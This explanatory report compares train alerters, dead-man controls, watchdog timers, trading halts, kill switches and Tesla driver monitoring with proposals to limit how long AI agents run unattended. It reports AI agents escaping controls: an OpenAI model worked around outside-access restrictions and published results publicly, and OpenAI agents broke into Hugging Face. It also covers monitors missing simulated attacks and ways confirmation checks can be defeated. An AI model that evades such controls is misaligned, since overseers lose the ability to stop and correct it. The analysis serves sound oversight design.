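# Watchdog timers, dead-man switches and trading circuit breakers as precedents for limiting how long AI agents run unattended

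## What kinds of device limit unattended machines, and why compare them with AI agents?

An AI agent is a system built on a general-purpose AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, that uses tools to pursue a goal without a person directing each step. The tools let it run code, edit files, use websites or send messages. It works in a loop of gathering information, taking an action and observing the outcome. The glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the software that keeps this loop going the "harness", and defines high autonomy as deciding and acting without frequent pauses for approval.

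Most runs are still short. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the company's coding agent, Claude Code, worked for a median of about 45 seconds before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The longest one in a thousand of these stretches grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. Those figures cover one product, in sessions where a user was taking part, and they are already old for this field. By July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described models whose actions may unfold over hours, days or even weeks. That same month, Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 466* that Claude Opus 4.7 had solved a programming task in 14 hours, for $251 of computing.

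Epoch and METR, two research organisations that measure AI progress, estimated that the same task would take a person between 2 and 17 weeks. A model's task horizon, the usual measure of AI progress, is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person would need. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses the term this way, so a horizon of 16 hours does not directly measure how long the agent runs.

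The length of task that AI agents can complete, measured in human working time, depends heavily on the kind of task. METR published its latest report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), relying on an account in The Information, puts the new figure at about a human working week. The figures are lower for everyday work inside AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents complete 46% of research tasks that need two to four hours of human work, and 35% of those that need four to eight. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam) calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, compared with four hours on METR's benchmark.

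For anyone who wants to limit running time, the conversion from human hours to agent hours matters more than this dispute. At 40 hours a week, 2 to 17 weeks of human work is 80 to 680 hours, which the agent in Clark's example completed in 14 hours. At that pace, an agent under an eight-hour limit copied from a human shift could do about one to ten weeks of human work. This pace comes from a single programming task, and the pace on other work may be much slower.

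### The proposal to cap unattended running

The unattended interval is the time a process may run before a person or an independent device must confirm that it may continue. One proposed safeguard for AI agents is to cap this interval. An agent might halt after two hours, for example, unless someone confirms that it may continue. A shorter run leaves less time for an error to grow or harm to spread before anyone checks.

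An agent's errors can grow because later steps build on earlier ones. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so an agent on a long job has to compress its earlier work into notes. *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) argues that a long run compounds whatever goes unchecked, while compression hides the evidence. Someone who checks after ten minutes can read nearly everything the agent did, but after ten days they will mostly be reading summaries.

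A long run also gives an agent more chances to try things it should not do. OpenAI described an internal test in which a model was told to post its results only to an internal channel. The model spent an hour finding a way past the restrictions on outside access, where earlier models had given up, and then published the results on a public site. A half-hour cap would have interrupted the search halfway.

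In a simple model, interrupting an unattended run reduces risk only if someone uses the pause to catch problems. Suppose each attempt has an independent 1% chance of ending in an action nobody wanted. Over 100 attempts, the chance of at least one such action is about 63%. If a cap splits the run into ten pieces of ten attempts, the chance within each piece falls below 10%, but the chance over the whole job stays at 63% unless the person who confirms each restart notices something and acts on it.

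Some evidence suggests that checking on agents could help prevent harm. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents escaped their intended controls and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), OpenAI believes that its present monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. A competent daily check might have caught the problem in time. But this is OpenAI's own reconstruction, using a system it improved after the incident, and a person glancing at a progress report might have noticed nothing odd.

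*Minimal Oversight* (2026) contains a formula for how long a chain of AI systems can run without human intervention:

T = B / μ

Here T is the longest expected time without intervention, B is the buffer (roughly, how far performance can fall before it becomes unacceptable) and μ is the rate at which performance drifts downwards. With a buffer of ten percentage points and a drift of two points an hour, T is five hours, and halving the drift would double it.

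The formula applies only when performance drifts steadily. If drift is negligible and performance wanders at random, the expected time to failure is infinite. The median time is still finite and grows with the square of the buffer, so doubling the buffer quadruples the median time. The case for a cap is therefore much clearer if agents get worse as they run, and there is evidence that they do worse on longer tasks.

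Clock time is also a rough measure of exposure, because a fast agent may take many times more actions in two hours than a slow one. The length of a run can instead be measured in actions or in tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes). Anthropic had Claude classify nearly a million individual agent actions, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. But an agent can send that email in its first minute, so no practical time limit would prevent it.

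A fixed timer also stops an attentive user's agent as often as a careless user's, although the attentive user gains less from the stop. In Anthropic's data, new users let Claude Code run without manual approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Yet the experienced users interrupted it more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concluded that effective oversight means being in a position to intervene when it matters, and does not require a person to approve every action.

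Still, users need a way to step in between setting an agent's rules and stopping it once it has begun to misbehave. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a study of incidents involving agents, describes how control shifts to those two stages as autonomy rises, because users have fewer chances to step in before an action takes effect. A cap on how long an agent runs unattended would restore such a chance.

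A time limit on an AI agent would have to sit outside the agent, because some agents don't keep to the time they are given. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) told agents how long to work, from about a minute to several days, and counted a run as on time if it came within 5% of the request. OpenAI's Astra met this standard, but Anthropic's Fable did not. Tests of agents already use external limits. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), a test run ends when the agent reaches its limit on time or steps, and one sign of such a cutoff is a last message announcing an action that never happened.

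### What the existing devices measure

Railways, aviation, stock exchanges and designers of embedded computers (the small computers inside machines) have all had to decide when to stop something that nobody may be watching closely. Their devices differ mainly in what they measure.

Dead-man controls and alerters both monitor whether an operator is present. A dead-man control is a handle or pedal that stops the machine when the operator lets go. An alerter, or vigilance device, is a timer in a train cab that sounds an alarm and then brakes if the driver has done nothing for a set time. A watchdog timer monitors a program's activity and restarts the computer unless the program resets the timer before it runs out. Duty limits, the legal maximums on working hours for pilots and others, restrict accumulated time. A trading halt responds to prices, which are external to any one participant. A kill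 switch cuts off one participant or program because of its own conduct.

A device's trip condition is the event that makes it act, and its reset is the signal that restarts the timer or lets a stopped process resume.

| Device | What it measures | Trip condition | Who can reset it | Condition after the stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dead-man control | Operator's grip or foot pressure | The operator lets go | The operator, often only once the train has stopped | Train at a standstill |
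| Alerter | Operator's recent activity | No response to the alarm within a set time | The driver, by pressing a button or moving a control | Train at a standstill |
| Watchdog timer | Signals from the running program | No signal before the countdown ends | The program itself | Computer restarts and the program begins afresh |
| Duty limit | Hours worked since the last rest | Legal maximum reached | Nobody; only a rest period restarts the count | Person off duty; a relief takes over or the work waits |
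| Trading halt | Market prices | Price move past a set threshold | The exchange, under published rules | Trading paused; traders keep the positions they hold |
| Kill switch | One participant's conduct | Breach of a limit, or a person's decision | Whoever operates the switch | Participant cut off; its earlier actions stand |

Most devices that use a clock limit the time between checks. A train with a working alerter can run for as long as its driver keeps responding, and a program that resets its watchdog on schedule can run for years. Trading halts and kill switches do not limit duration, since a calm market or a well-behaved participant never trips them. Only the duty limit restricts how long work can continue when it is going well, and it applies to people, who get tired.

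So "limit how long an agent runs unattended" can mean two different rules. Under a check-in rule, modelled on the alerter, a person who confirms every two hours can keep an agent running for 30 days with 360 confirmations. Under a ceiling, modelled on the duty limit, the agent stops after a fixed total time, no matter how many people confirm. The argument that errors grow over time could support a ceiling if a fresh start clears them, but the argument that people need a chance to intervene supports only the check-in.

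### Who has drawn the comparison with AI

So far, much of the explicit borrowing from machines to AI agents has involved the kill switch. TechTarget, a computing trade publisher, likens a kill switch for business agents to the red emergency-stop button on a factory machine, and recommends keeping it outside the agent's reasoning loop so that the agent cannot override it. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells a product called "Agent Kill Switch". Axios reported that it can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account by blocking the credentials the agent needs.

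These tools work only if a person or monitoring program notices a problem. Axios also reported a test of Anthropic's automated monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, with ten trials of each. The monitoring missed half of the attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight every time. A device that stops the agent by default doesn't depend on detecting a problem, which is probably the best argument for adding a timer to a kill switch.

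OpenAI combines the two. The process starts when its monitoring raises an alarm about an agent, but the staff on duty must then pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes.

Others would build a dead-man switch into the hardware. In the simplest version, a timer cuts power to a computing cluster unless a person resets the timer, perhaps once a week. *Crypto-fed Computation*, a proposal on an internet forum, replaces the timer with single-use cryptographic keys, which the cluster must keep requesting from a controller to continue computing. The keys limit the amount of computation, which avoids the trouble with clock time, though anyone who stole the controller's keys could defeat the system.

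The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed in 2024 that advanced AI chips should need a valid "operating license" to run. PC Gamer's *AI kill switches have been proposed by several academic institutions* describes a similar mechanism from a paper published the same year. A co-processor on the chip checks a certificate that needs periodic renewal, and slows or disables the chip if the certificate has expired.

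An AI agent cannot easily talk its way past a hardware limit that shuts down its power supply. But hardware limits work only on equipment that has them, so a model copied to ordinary chips is no longer limited. A lapsed licence also stops every program on the chip, including the harmless ones. And whoever controls the reset gains a good deal of power, as does anyone who can deceive or threaten that person.

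At least one agent does the opposite of a dead-man control, which stops a train when the driver is absent. In a case study in *GenericAgent* (2026), the agent began choosing and carrying out its own tasks overnight once the user had been away for more than 30 minutes. Its designers instead limited what it could do. It could inspect, report, build tools and do reversible maintenance, but its policy ruled out outside publication, payments and destructive changes to the system.

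### Other things called "circuit breaker"

A trading halt is also called a market circuit breaker, after the electrical switch that cuts the current when it exceeds a safe level. Some proposals would apply this kind of halt to many AI agents at once. Two other things in computing are also called circuit breakers.

In software engineering, a circuit breaker is a pattern for handling a failing service. A program calls the service through a small piece of code that counts failures. Once the failures pass a threshold, that code blocks further calls for a while, then lets a trial call through. If the trial succeeds, normal calls resume. This keeps requests from piling up on a service that cannot answer them. The calling program keeps running, so an agent behind such a breaker loses one tool and may try another.

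TechTarget uses the term more loosely, for automatic triggers that halt an agent's misbehaving parts when the agent exceeds a limit on spending or activity rate, which are kill switches in the classification above.

In AI safety research, "circuit breaker" is also the name of a training method. Developers alter a model's internal processing so that it breaks off or refuses when it starts to produce harmful output. This kind of circuit breaker has no timer or reset, and it responds to what the model is producing regardless of how long the agent has been running.

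## How do dead-man controls and alerters on trains work, and when have they failed?

The simplest dead-man control on a train is a spring-loaded handle or pedal that the driver must keep pressed for the train to run. If the driver faints or leaves the seat, the spring pushes it back, which cuts the power and applies the brakes. There is no timer, so the train begins to stop as soon as the driver releases it.

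A dead-man pedal detects only pressure, so a heavy enough object or the leg of a driver who has collapsed in the seat has the same effect as a driver's foot. Drivers also have a motive to weigh the pedal down, because holding one position for a whole shift is tiring. *Test of Alerter/Emergency Braking System* (Rohter and Jacobius, 1990), a report for the US railway regulator, identifies this restriction on the driver's position as the pedal's significant disadvantage.

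Another option was a device that the driver reset by hand every so often, which freed the driver's feet but added a task. The simulator that Rohter and Jacobius used had a more refined device, a sensor that reset at any touch from the driver. An occasional short circuit rigged to the driver's seat could defeat it.

The alerter they later tested reset whenever the driver used the throttle, brakes, horn, bell or sander, which drops sand on the rails for grip. A driver who used these controls often enough would never hear an alarm. The alerter was also harder to cheat, because faking a signal meant moving one of the train's real controls.

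According to their report's description of the new device, crews found all the older ones a nuisance, which "inevitably" led some crews to bypass or disable them. The description may overstate their faults a little because it is introducing a replacement, but the seat trick suggests that the complaint was real.

### The American rule, step by step

Under the US Federal Railroad Administration's current requirements, set out in *Locomotive Safety Standards* (2012), an alerter must detect a change in the controls it monitors. A control that stays in one position does not reset the timer, so holding it down with a weight no longer works.

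The rule is section 229.140 of title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations. In FindLaw's text, it covers the locomotive from which the driver controls the train, if that locomotive runs faster than 25 mph. Locomotives entering service for the first time had to comply from June 2013, and all others from January 2017. Passenger locomotives come under a separate part of the code.

The timer starts again from zero whenever the driver does one of six things:

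- moves the throttle
- moves the handle of the dynamic brake, which slows the train with its own motors
- moves the horn handle
- moves the bell switch
- moves the handle of the automatic brake, which works along the whole train
- releases the locomotive's own brakes by pressing down their valve handle

At least three of the six must work at any given time. There must also be a manual reset.

If the driver does none of these things, the timer runs out and an alarm sounds. Locomotives that entered service from June 2013 must also show the driver a visual warning at least five seconds before the alarm. If the driver still does nothing, a "penalty" brake application stops the train.

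Before the train leaves its first terminal, the crew has to test the alerter by letting its timer run out and checking that the penalty brakes come on. This tests every link between the timer and the brakes. The Federal Railroad Administration wanted the test done each time a locomotive becomes the lead locomotive.

The agency wanted several resets because different actions would require "differentiated cognitive actions" and help to stop a driver from repeating the same reset by reflex. The aim is sensible, but the rule only partly achieves it. It requires the railway to provide several resets but does not require the driver to vary them, so a driver can keep pressing the same manual button.

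Two rail unions also wanted alerters on trains that run below 25 mph. The agency refused, partly because many small railways only move freight short distances, and partly because slow trains do less damage. It estimated that over 20 years the alerter requirement would cost about $4.5 million and save about $2.3 million through fewer accidents, both discounted at 7% a year. Most freight locomotives already had alerters, so these figures cover the minority that didn't, plus the cost of the tests.

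### Why the interval is really a distance

The rule sets the length of the timer by a formula:

seconds = 2400 ÷ track speed in mph

The interval in seconds is 2400 divided by the train's speed in mph, which gives 120 seconds at 20 mph, 40 seconds at 60 mph and 30 seconds at 80 mph. At any speed, the train travels two-thirds of a mile in one interval (2400 ÷ 3,600 seconds per hour).

So the rule limits how far a train may travel without input from its driver. The time limit is however long the train takes to cover that distance at its current speed. The distance limit is approximate, because the rule allows a tolerance of 10 seconds either way, and a fast train can travel far in that time. Below 20 mph, the interval is instead 110 to 130 seconds, whatever the speed.

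| Speed | Interval | Distance in one interval | Distance with the tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mph | 120 s (fixed) | 0.33 miles | 0.31 to 0.36 miles |
| 20 mph | 120 s | 0.67 miles | 0.61 to 0.72 miles |
| 45 mph | 53 s | 0.67 miles | 0.54 to 0.79 miles |
| 60 mph | 40 s | 0.67 miles | 0.50 to 0.83 miles |
| 80 mph | 30 s | 0.67 miles | 0.44 to 0.89 miles |

The fixed interval at low speeds came later, after the Association of American Railroads, the industry's trade body, objected to the original rule. The formula would have given a train at 10 mph four minutes between checks, while the association's standard capped the interval at about two minutes. The association argued that more frequent alerts would be safer and asked for permission to use shorter intervals at every speed.

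In a second notice, also titled *Locomotive Safety Standards* (2012), the agency accepted the association's two-minute limit for speeds below 20 mph and kept its formula for higher speeds. To show how much a few seconds can matter, it cited a rear-end collision at Red Oak, Iowa, in April 2011 that killed two people. The train was moving at about 23 mph and crashed roughly seven seconds, or about 240 feet, before the alerter would have acted. The agency conceded that neither its formula nor the two-minute limit would have prevented the deaths.

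A train with an unresponsive driver can also travel farther than two-thirds of a mile, because the warnings take time. The rule does not specify how long the alarm may sound before the brakes come on. The warnings lasted 23 seconds on the device that Rohter and Jacobius tested. A train at 60 mph covers nearly four-tenths of a mile in that time, and then needs more distance to stop.

### The simulator test

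It is hard to show that an alerter helps. Rohter and Jacobius put 16 Soo Line Railroad drivers in a full-scale locomotive simulator that showed film of track they normally drove. Each driver made four runs of about an hour and a half over two days, with the alerter in the cab on only one of the days, so each served as his own comparison. The study also compared rested drivers with unrested ones. A standard scoring system rated each run on braking, throttle use, forces in the train and signals at road crossings.

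Drivers scored about the same with the alerter (79.8% on average) as without it (80.5%). Unrested drivers, whom it should have helped most, averaged 79.5% with it and 80.7% without. First-stage alarms were more frequent when drivers were unrested, which suggests that the device did detect some difference. No driver ignored the alarm long enough to trigger the brakes in any run.

This is weak evidence against alerters, because the drivers were probably not very tired. The researchers had planned to test them straight after a shift, but the drivers interpreted the law on working hours as forbidding this, so "unrested" came to mean at least four hours of work or simulator driving beforehand. Rested drivers scored 80.2% on average and unrested drivers 80.1%. Coming back for a second session raised scores by a full point, more than the difference the alerter made.

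The score also measured how smoothly someone drove, whereas an alerter is meant for the rare moment when nobody is driving. The researchers tried to stage an emergency by having locomotives approach on the same track at the end of one run in four, but every driver arrived slowly enough to cope.

### Drivers who answered without noticing

Accidents show more clearly how alerters fail, though they are a skewed sample because nobody investigates the trains that an alerter stopped in time. The Federal Railroad Administration's 2012 notice describes three collisions that the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, had examined.

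In 1990, a freight train with an alerter failed to stop at a signal at Sugar Valley, Georgia, and collided with another train. Tests showed the alerter would have begun its alarm cycle as the train approached the signal. The NTSB thought the driver was probably distracted or in a "micro-sleep", a lapse of a few seconds, and that he could have cancelled the alarm by reflex while asleep.

Seven years later, at Delia, Kansas, a train without an alerter ran through a siding and hit a passing train. In response, the NTSB asked for a "cognitive alerter system" that an engineer could not reset by reflex. The Federal Railroad Administration maintains that its 2012 rule meets this request. That overstates what the rule does, because a sleepy engineer can still perform the manual reset it requires.

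In 2005, a train without an alerter passed a red signal at Anding, Mississippi, and collided head-on with another train, killing all four crew members. The NTSB calculated that an alerter would have gone off four or five times in the four minutes after the train passed the previous signal. It thought a driver was unlikely to be able to reset the device that many times by reflex without becoming more aware.

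A 1997 collision between two freight trains in New South Wales, Australia, casts doubt on that reasoning. One crew had passed signals at danger and kept acknowledging the vigilance device until the collision was inevitable. With this type of device, a crew member had to press a button at least once every 60 seconds. Otherwise a light flashed, a bell rang, and finally the brakes came on. Haworth, Regan and Larsson (2000) reviewed the system in *The effectiveness of driver vigilance control systems on locomotives* and concluded that crews could work it largely without conscious attention.

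The two findings may be compatible. The Australian crews had to press the button every minute, whatever else they were doing, and an action repeated that often becomes a habit. An alerter that resets when the driver uses the controls requires a response only after the driver has done nothing for a while, so its alarm is rarer and the driver is less likely to answer it out of habit. But this is a guess about how habits form, and Sugar Valley suggests that a single reflexive response at the wrong moment can defeat an alerter.

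Haworth and colleagues also found faults in the position and colour of the warning lights and in how the lights and sounds worked. They recommended improvements that they expected to make a similar accident less likely, but not impossible.

### Hoxie, Arkansas

In August 2014, an alerter failed near Hoxie without any action by the driver. At 2:28 in the morning, a southbound Union Pacific freight train travelling at 45 mph hit a northbound one head-on. The two southbound crew members died, the two northbound crew members were seriously injured, and about 500 people had to leave their homes.

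According to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Accident Investigation Report HQ-2014-10*, the southbound train passed a flashing yellow signal, then a yellow, then a red. The throttle stayed in the same position until the impact. A little earlier, the conductor of a work train had watched the southbound train go by and radioed that it looked fine, but he didn't get the usual reply. The missing reply was a fairly good sign that something was wrong in the cab, but no device monitored for it.

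The alerter took no action because each blast of the horn reset it. The locomotive had an automatic horn sequencer, which sounds the warning pattern for road crossings. According to ISHN, a workplace safety magazine, one push of a foot pedal starts the sequencer, and the horn then sounds continually. In Occupational Health & Safety's *NTSB Meeting on 2014 Freight Trains' Collision* (2016), the board's acting chairman, Christopher Hart, complained that the alerters had treated automated events "as if they had been human inputs". Under the regulation, movement of the horn handle counts as a reset, but on this locomotive the sound of the horn counted, whatever had caused it.

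The Federal Railroad Administration (2015) later determined that the horn stopped 44 seconds before the impact. At 45 mph the alerter's interval was 53 seconds, so the alarm was still nine seconds away when the trains collided. The agency then tested another locomotive from the same series, and its alerter also reset at every automatic horn blast.

A working alerter might have saved the crew. The Associated Press' *Automatic horn may be behind fatal Arkansas train crash* reports that the NTSB told railways the crew would have received at least three warnings with different wiring. This fits the signal numbers, which appear to follow the mileposts and would put the flashing yellow about 2.3 miles before the crash, or a little over three warning intervals of two-thirds of a mile. If the crew had slept through the first warning, the brakes would have come on with perhaps a mile and a half to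 go.

The Federal Railroad Administration said it could not determine whether an alarm would have prevented the collision. A half-asleep driver might have cancelled the alarm, as the NTSB believed could have happened at Sugar Valley.

The two agencies also disagree about whether the southbound crew was tired. The NTSB's *Collision of Two Union Pacific Railroad Freight Trains* concludes that both men had fallen asleep because of the driver's poorly treated sleep apnoea, the conductor's irregular schedule and the time of day. The Federal Railroad Administration ran their work histories through fatigue software and found that fatigue was "not probable" for either man. The same software rated fatigue as probable for the northbound driver, who was awake and saw the headlights coming. It uses default sleep settings when an employee has given no information, and the southbound crew could not be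 interviewed. The NTSB's account is more convincing because it explains the unanswered radio call and the three missed signals.

### Checking the train instead of the driver

The NTSB also found that a working positive train control system would have prevented the Hoxie collision. In such a system, a computer on the locomotive tracks the train's position and speed and receives the limits ahead, such as a red signal or a lower speed limit. It continuously calculates the train's stopping distance and applies the brakes if the driver doesn't slow down in time.

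At Hoxie, the red signal would have been such a limit, whether or not the driver was asleep or the horn was resetting the alerter, because positive train control needs no evidence about the driver. Transport Topics' *NTSB Rules Crew Was Likely Asleep During Fatal Arkansas Freight Train Crash* reported in 2016 that Congress had told railways to install the system by 2018.

Safety bodies have tended to treat alerters as the fallback where collision-prevention technology is missing. After the Anding collision, the NTSB asked for alerters on lead locomotives wherever the track had no positive train control. Haworth and colleagues tried to improve the alerter button because collision-prevention technology was not considered feasible across the whole New South Wales network.

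Positive train control works only if somebody has defined in advance where the train may go and how fast, in a form that a computer can check. It generally won't stop a train for a lorry stuck on a crossing, because no signal marks the lorry. The nearest equivalent for an AI agent is a fixed check on its actions, such as a spending cap or a list of websites it may contact. These checks work whether or not anyone is watching, which is a strong argument for them. But many of the things an agent might do wrong would not break any limit set in advance.

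Unlike a train, an AI agent can also look for gaps in its controls, which is roughly what an OpenAI model did when it spent an hour getting around its restrictions on outside access.

### Who sends the "continue"?

An alerter for AI agents would pause an agent unless someone periodically confirmed that it could continue. This works only if the confirmation has to come from an attentive person. That is already hard to ensure in a train cab, as the rigged seat and the Australian button show. It is harder for an agent, because the confirmation is just a message that any program with the right access can send. A script of a few lines could send it every two hours for a month.

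People would have reasons to write that script, since an agent that stops at two in the morning and waits for its owner to wake up loses most of a night's work, which is a bigger nuisance than holding down a pedal. The check could also be defeated without anyone intending to cheat. An agent that manages several others may approve their requests to continue as part of its job. The horn sequencer at Hoxie was also a convenience, and it was probably not fitted to silence the alerter. A program that resets its own timer is a similar problem.

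Drivers produce most of their resets simply by driving. Someone who has handed a task to an agent, like anyone supervising automation, has no controls to move, so the check has to be a separate demand on their attention. That is closer to the Australian button than to the American alerter.

A developer could require proof that a person is there, such as a fingerprint or a physical security key. This would stop the simple script, but it would not show that the person had looked at what the agent was doing. Similarly, the crew in New South Wales were present in their cab without necessarily paying attention.

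The NTSB's idea of a cognitive alerter goes further. A version for AI agents might ask the user which file the agent changed last, or whether they expected its latest payment, and let the agent resume only after a correct answer. Questions could work quite well in a train cab, because a sleeping driver can't answer them and nothing else in the cab can either. But an AI agent can probably answer the questions about its own work, so a user in a hurry could get the answers from the agent.

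## Does checking on a human supervisor work when the machine does the task?

A train driver is busy driving, but the user of an AI agent mostly watches, and people are bad at watching for long. Psychologists began to study this problem during the Second World War, when British radar observers flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay to look for German submarines. The observers were well trained and motivated, but they missed more of the submarines' radar blips the longer they had been on watch.

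The Royal Air Force asked for help, and Norman Mackworth built a laboratory version of the job called the Clock Test. Military personnel watched a pointer that moved in single steps and had to spot an occasional double step. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review of this research, accuracy fell by about 10% in the first 30 minutes and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

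Many later experiments found the same pattern. The decline was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15. So if someone watched an agent continuously, a two-hour timer would prompt them to confirm long after their attention had reached its low point.

A watcher can miss more signals over time because they can no longer tell them from the background, or because they have become less willing to report them. Much of the decline seems to come from reluctance. After an hour in which almost nothing happens, people expect nothing to happen and need stronger evidence before they speak up. They seem to become less able to perceive signals only in very demanding tasks, where signals are hard to distinguish, events come quickly or the watcher has to hold a lot in memory.

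Following an agent's log is often that kind of task. A harmful command can look much like a harmless one, the next command arrives within seconds, and whether a step is wrong may depend on an instruction given hours earlier.

But the half-hour figure doesn't apply to every monitoring task. In experiments by Adams and his associates, people monitored between 6 and 36 sources at once for several hours, and their performance declined little or not at all, though they missed signals throughout. Supervising an agent on varied work may be more like those experiments than like watching a clock.

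### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, considered what the vigilance research meant for automated factories and aircraft. She argued that automation can worsen the problems with human operators that designers hoped it would remove.

Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to watch for faults. When faults are rare, nobody can watch effectively for more than about half an hour, so an automatic alarm has to detect them. Somebody then has to notice if the alarm fails, but operators will not closely monitor equipment that has worked well for a long time. They also get less practice at detecting faults as the machine becomes more reliable.

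Bainbridge then argues that the monitor's task is "impossible" even for an operator with perfect attention. Companies install an automatic system because it does the job better than a person. It decides faster and considers more factors, so the operator cannot verify each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If human judgement wasn't good enough for the original task, it is hard to see why it should be good enough for judging the results.

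Taking over is also difficult. Operators who controlled a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has just responded to an alarm lacks this understanding, and their manual skills have probably faded.

This argument is weaker for AI agents when users can judge a result without following the decisions that led to it. They often can, for example by seeing whether a program runs or checking a hotel booking against the dates they asked for. The argument is much stronger for harm that leaves the result intact, such as when an agent finishes the job but copies private data to the wrong place along the way.

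Bainbridge also recommended that a system shut itself down where this is simple and cheap. Where a person must follow the computer's decisions in detail, she suggested that the computer make them by methods and at a speed the person can follow, even if that is less efficient. Few users would welcome slower AI agents, since speed is one of the main reasons to use them.

### How a car checks its driver

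Partly automated cars are the closest example in use. The car steers, accelerates and brakes, while the driver remains responsible and must be ready to take over. A device checks the driver, much as an alerter does on a train, but the driver has very little to do.

Tesla's Autopilot combines Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane, with cruise control that keeps its distance from the vehicle in front. Tesla requires drivers using Autosteer to keep their hands on the wheel and their attention on the road.

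The simpler kind of check uses a sensor to measure torque, the turning force that resting hands usually apply slightly to a steering wheel. Like a dead-man pedal, the sensor responds to force from any source. InsideEVs reports that drivers of older Teslas could pass the check by jamming an orange or a ball into the wheel. Tesla addressed this in later models.

A driver-facing camera is a more direct check. Software estimates where the driver is looking from the position of their head and eyes, so it can catch someone who has both hands on the wheel but is reading a phone. However, the camera needs a clear view of the face, and a driver can cover the lens.

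If a check fails, the car begins a series of visual and audible alerts. In its recall report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, Tesla added a penalty. Drivers who repeatedly fail to show they are paying attention eventually lose the use of Autosteer.

A train alerter keeps no such record, so a driver can let the alarm sound and cancel it 20 times in a night without shortening the next countdown. A timer for AI agents could keep a record, as the car does, and shorten the interval for a user who had repeatedly approved runs that went wrong.

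### What the regulator found

NHTSA opened its investigation in August 2021, after Teslas on Autopilot hit stationary emergency vehicles. The early findings showed a problem with checking whether drivers' hands are on the wheel. The Drive's *Tesla Nearing Recall for Autopilot as Feds Escalate Investigation* reports that in 11 crashes, data indicated that the driver's hands were on the wheel, yet the driver took no evasive action in the last two to five seconds. Nine of the cars gave no attention alert until the last minute before the collision, and some gave none at all.

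The full investigation covered 956 crashes reported up to August 2023. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) sets aside 489 of them, for example because the data was insufficient or another driver was at fault, and sorts the remaining 467 into three groups:

- 211 in which the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver had time to avoid, or at least to hit less hard
- 145 in which the car left the road in slippery conditions
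- 111 in which it left the road after the driver had switched off Autosteer by accident

The crashes include at least 13 in which people died and misuse by the driver played an apparent role.

For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could estimate how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports five seconds or more in 59 cases and at least ten seconds in 19. At 70 mph, a car covers more than 500 feet in five seconds. In a related set of 135 incidents, 82% of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

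These drivers had crashed "despite fulfilling" Tesla's criteria for an engaged driver. The device was working as designed, but passing its test was too weak a sign that a driver was paying attention.

NHTSA also compared Autopilot with similar systems from other manufacturers and called Tesla an outlier for pairing weak checks on drivers with a system they could use very freely. Autopilot resisted drivers who tried to adjust the steering, and switched Autosteer off if they persisted. The other systems NHTSA tested let drivers steer and then resumed by themselves, so drivers could keep doing a little of the driving, which gives them a reason to watch the road.

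The crash data shows that a driver could pass the check and still not be watching, but it does not show how much the checks helped. Investigators looked only at crashes, so they could not count the drivers whom an alert had roused in time. They also could not calculate a reliable crash rate, because the crashes Tesla learns of by remote data link are mostly those that set off an airbag or a similar device, and only 18% of crashes that US police record involve airbag deployments. Measuring the effect of the checks would take a controlled study in which comparable drivers covered the same roads with and without them.

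### Did the remedy work?

Tesla did not accept NHTSA's analysis, but in December 2023 it agreed to recall all 2,031,220 cars in the affected group "in the interest of resolving" the investigation. The remedy was a software update that made the visual alerts more prominent, simplified switching Autosteer on and off, and added the suspension for repeat offenders and extra checks away from motorways.

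By April 2024 NHTSA was asking whether the remedy was enough. In *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), it lists 20 crashes in updated cars and objects that part of the remedy was optional and easy for a driver to reverse. Twenty crashes among two million cars are hard to interpret without knowing how far the cars had driven on Autopilot.

*NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (PropertyCasualty360, 2024) reports that, in the regulator's own test with the cabin camera covered, investigators could not identify any difference in when the warnings began before and after Tesla's Autopilot update. Any improvement in the timing of warnings therefore seems to have depended on the camera, which a driver can block to avoid the check.

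NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 2,007,492 Teslas, or 98.8% of those recalled, had the new software by the end of 2025. Tesla has delivered the remedy, but drivers may be no more attentive than before.

In March 2026 NHTSA escalated a separate investigation into Tesla's more ambitious driving software, now called Full Self-Driving (Supervised). The Associated Press's *Tesla faces wider probe of self-driving feature* (2026) describes nine crashes in fog and other poor visibility in which the software did not warn drivers early enough to take over. The investigation could lead to a recall of 3.2 million cars. Tesla has told the regulator that newer software would have prevented three of the crashes.

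This is Bainbridge's problem of who notices when the alarm fails. The cameras weren't detecting the hazards, so the software was unlikely to warn the driver. A driver who relied on the alert to know when to pay attention could otherwise notice a hazard only by watching the road.

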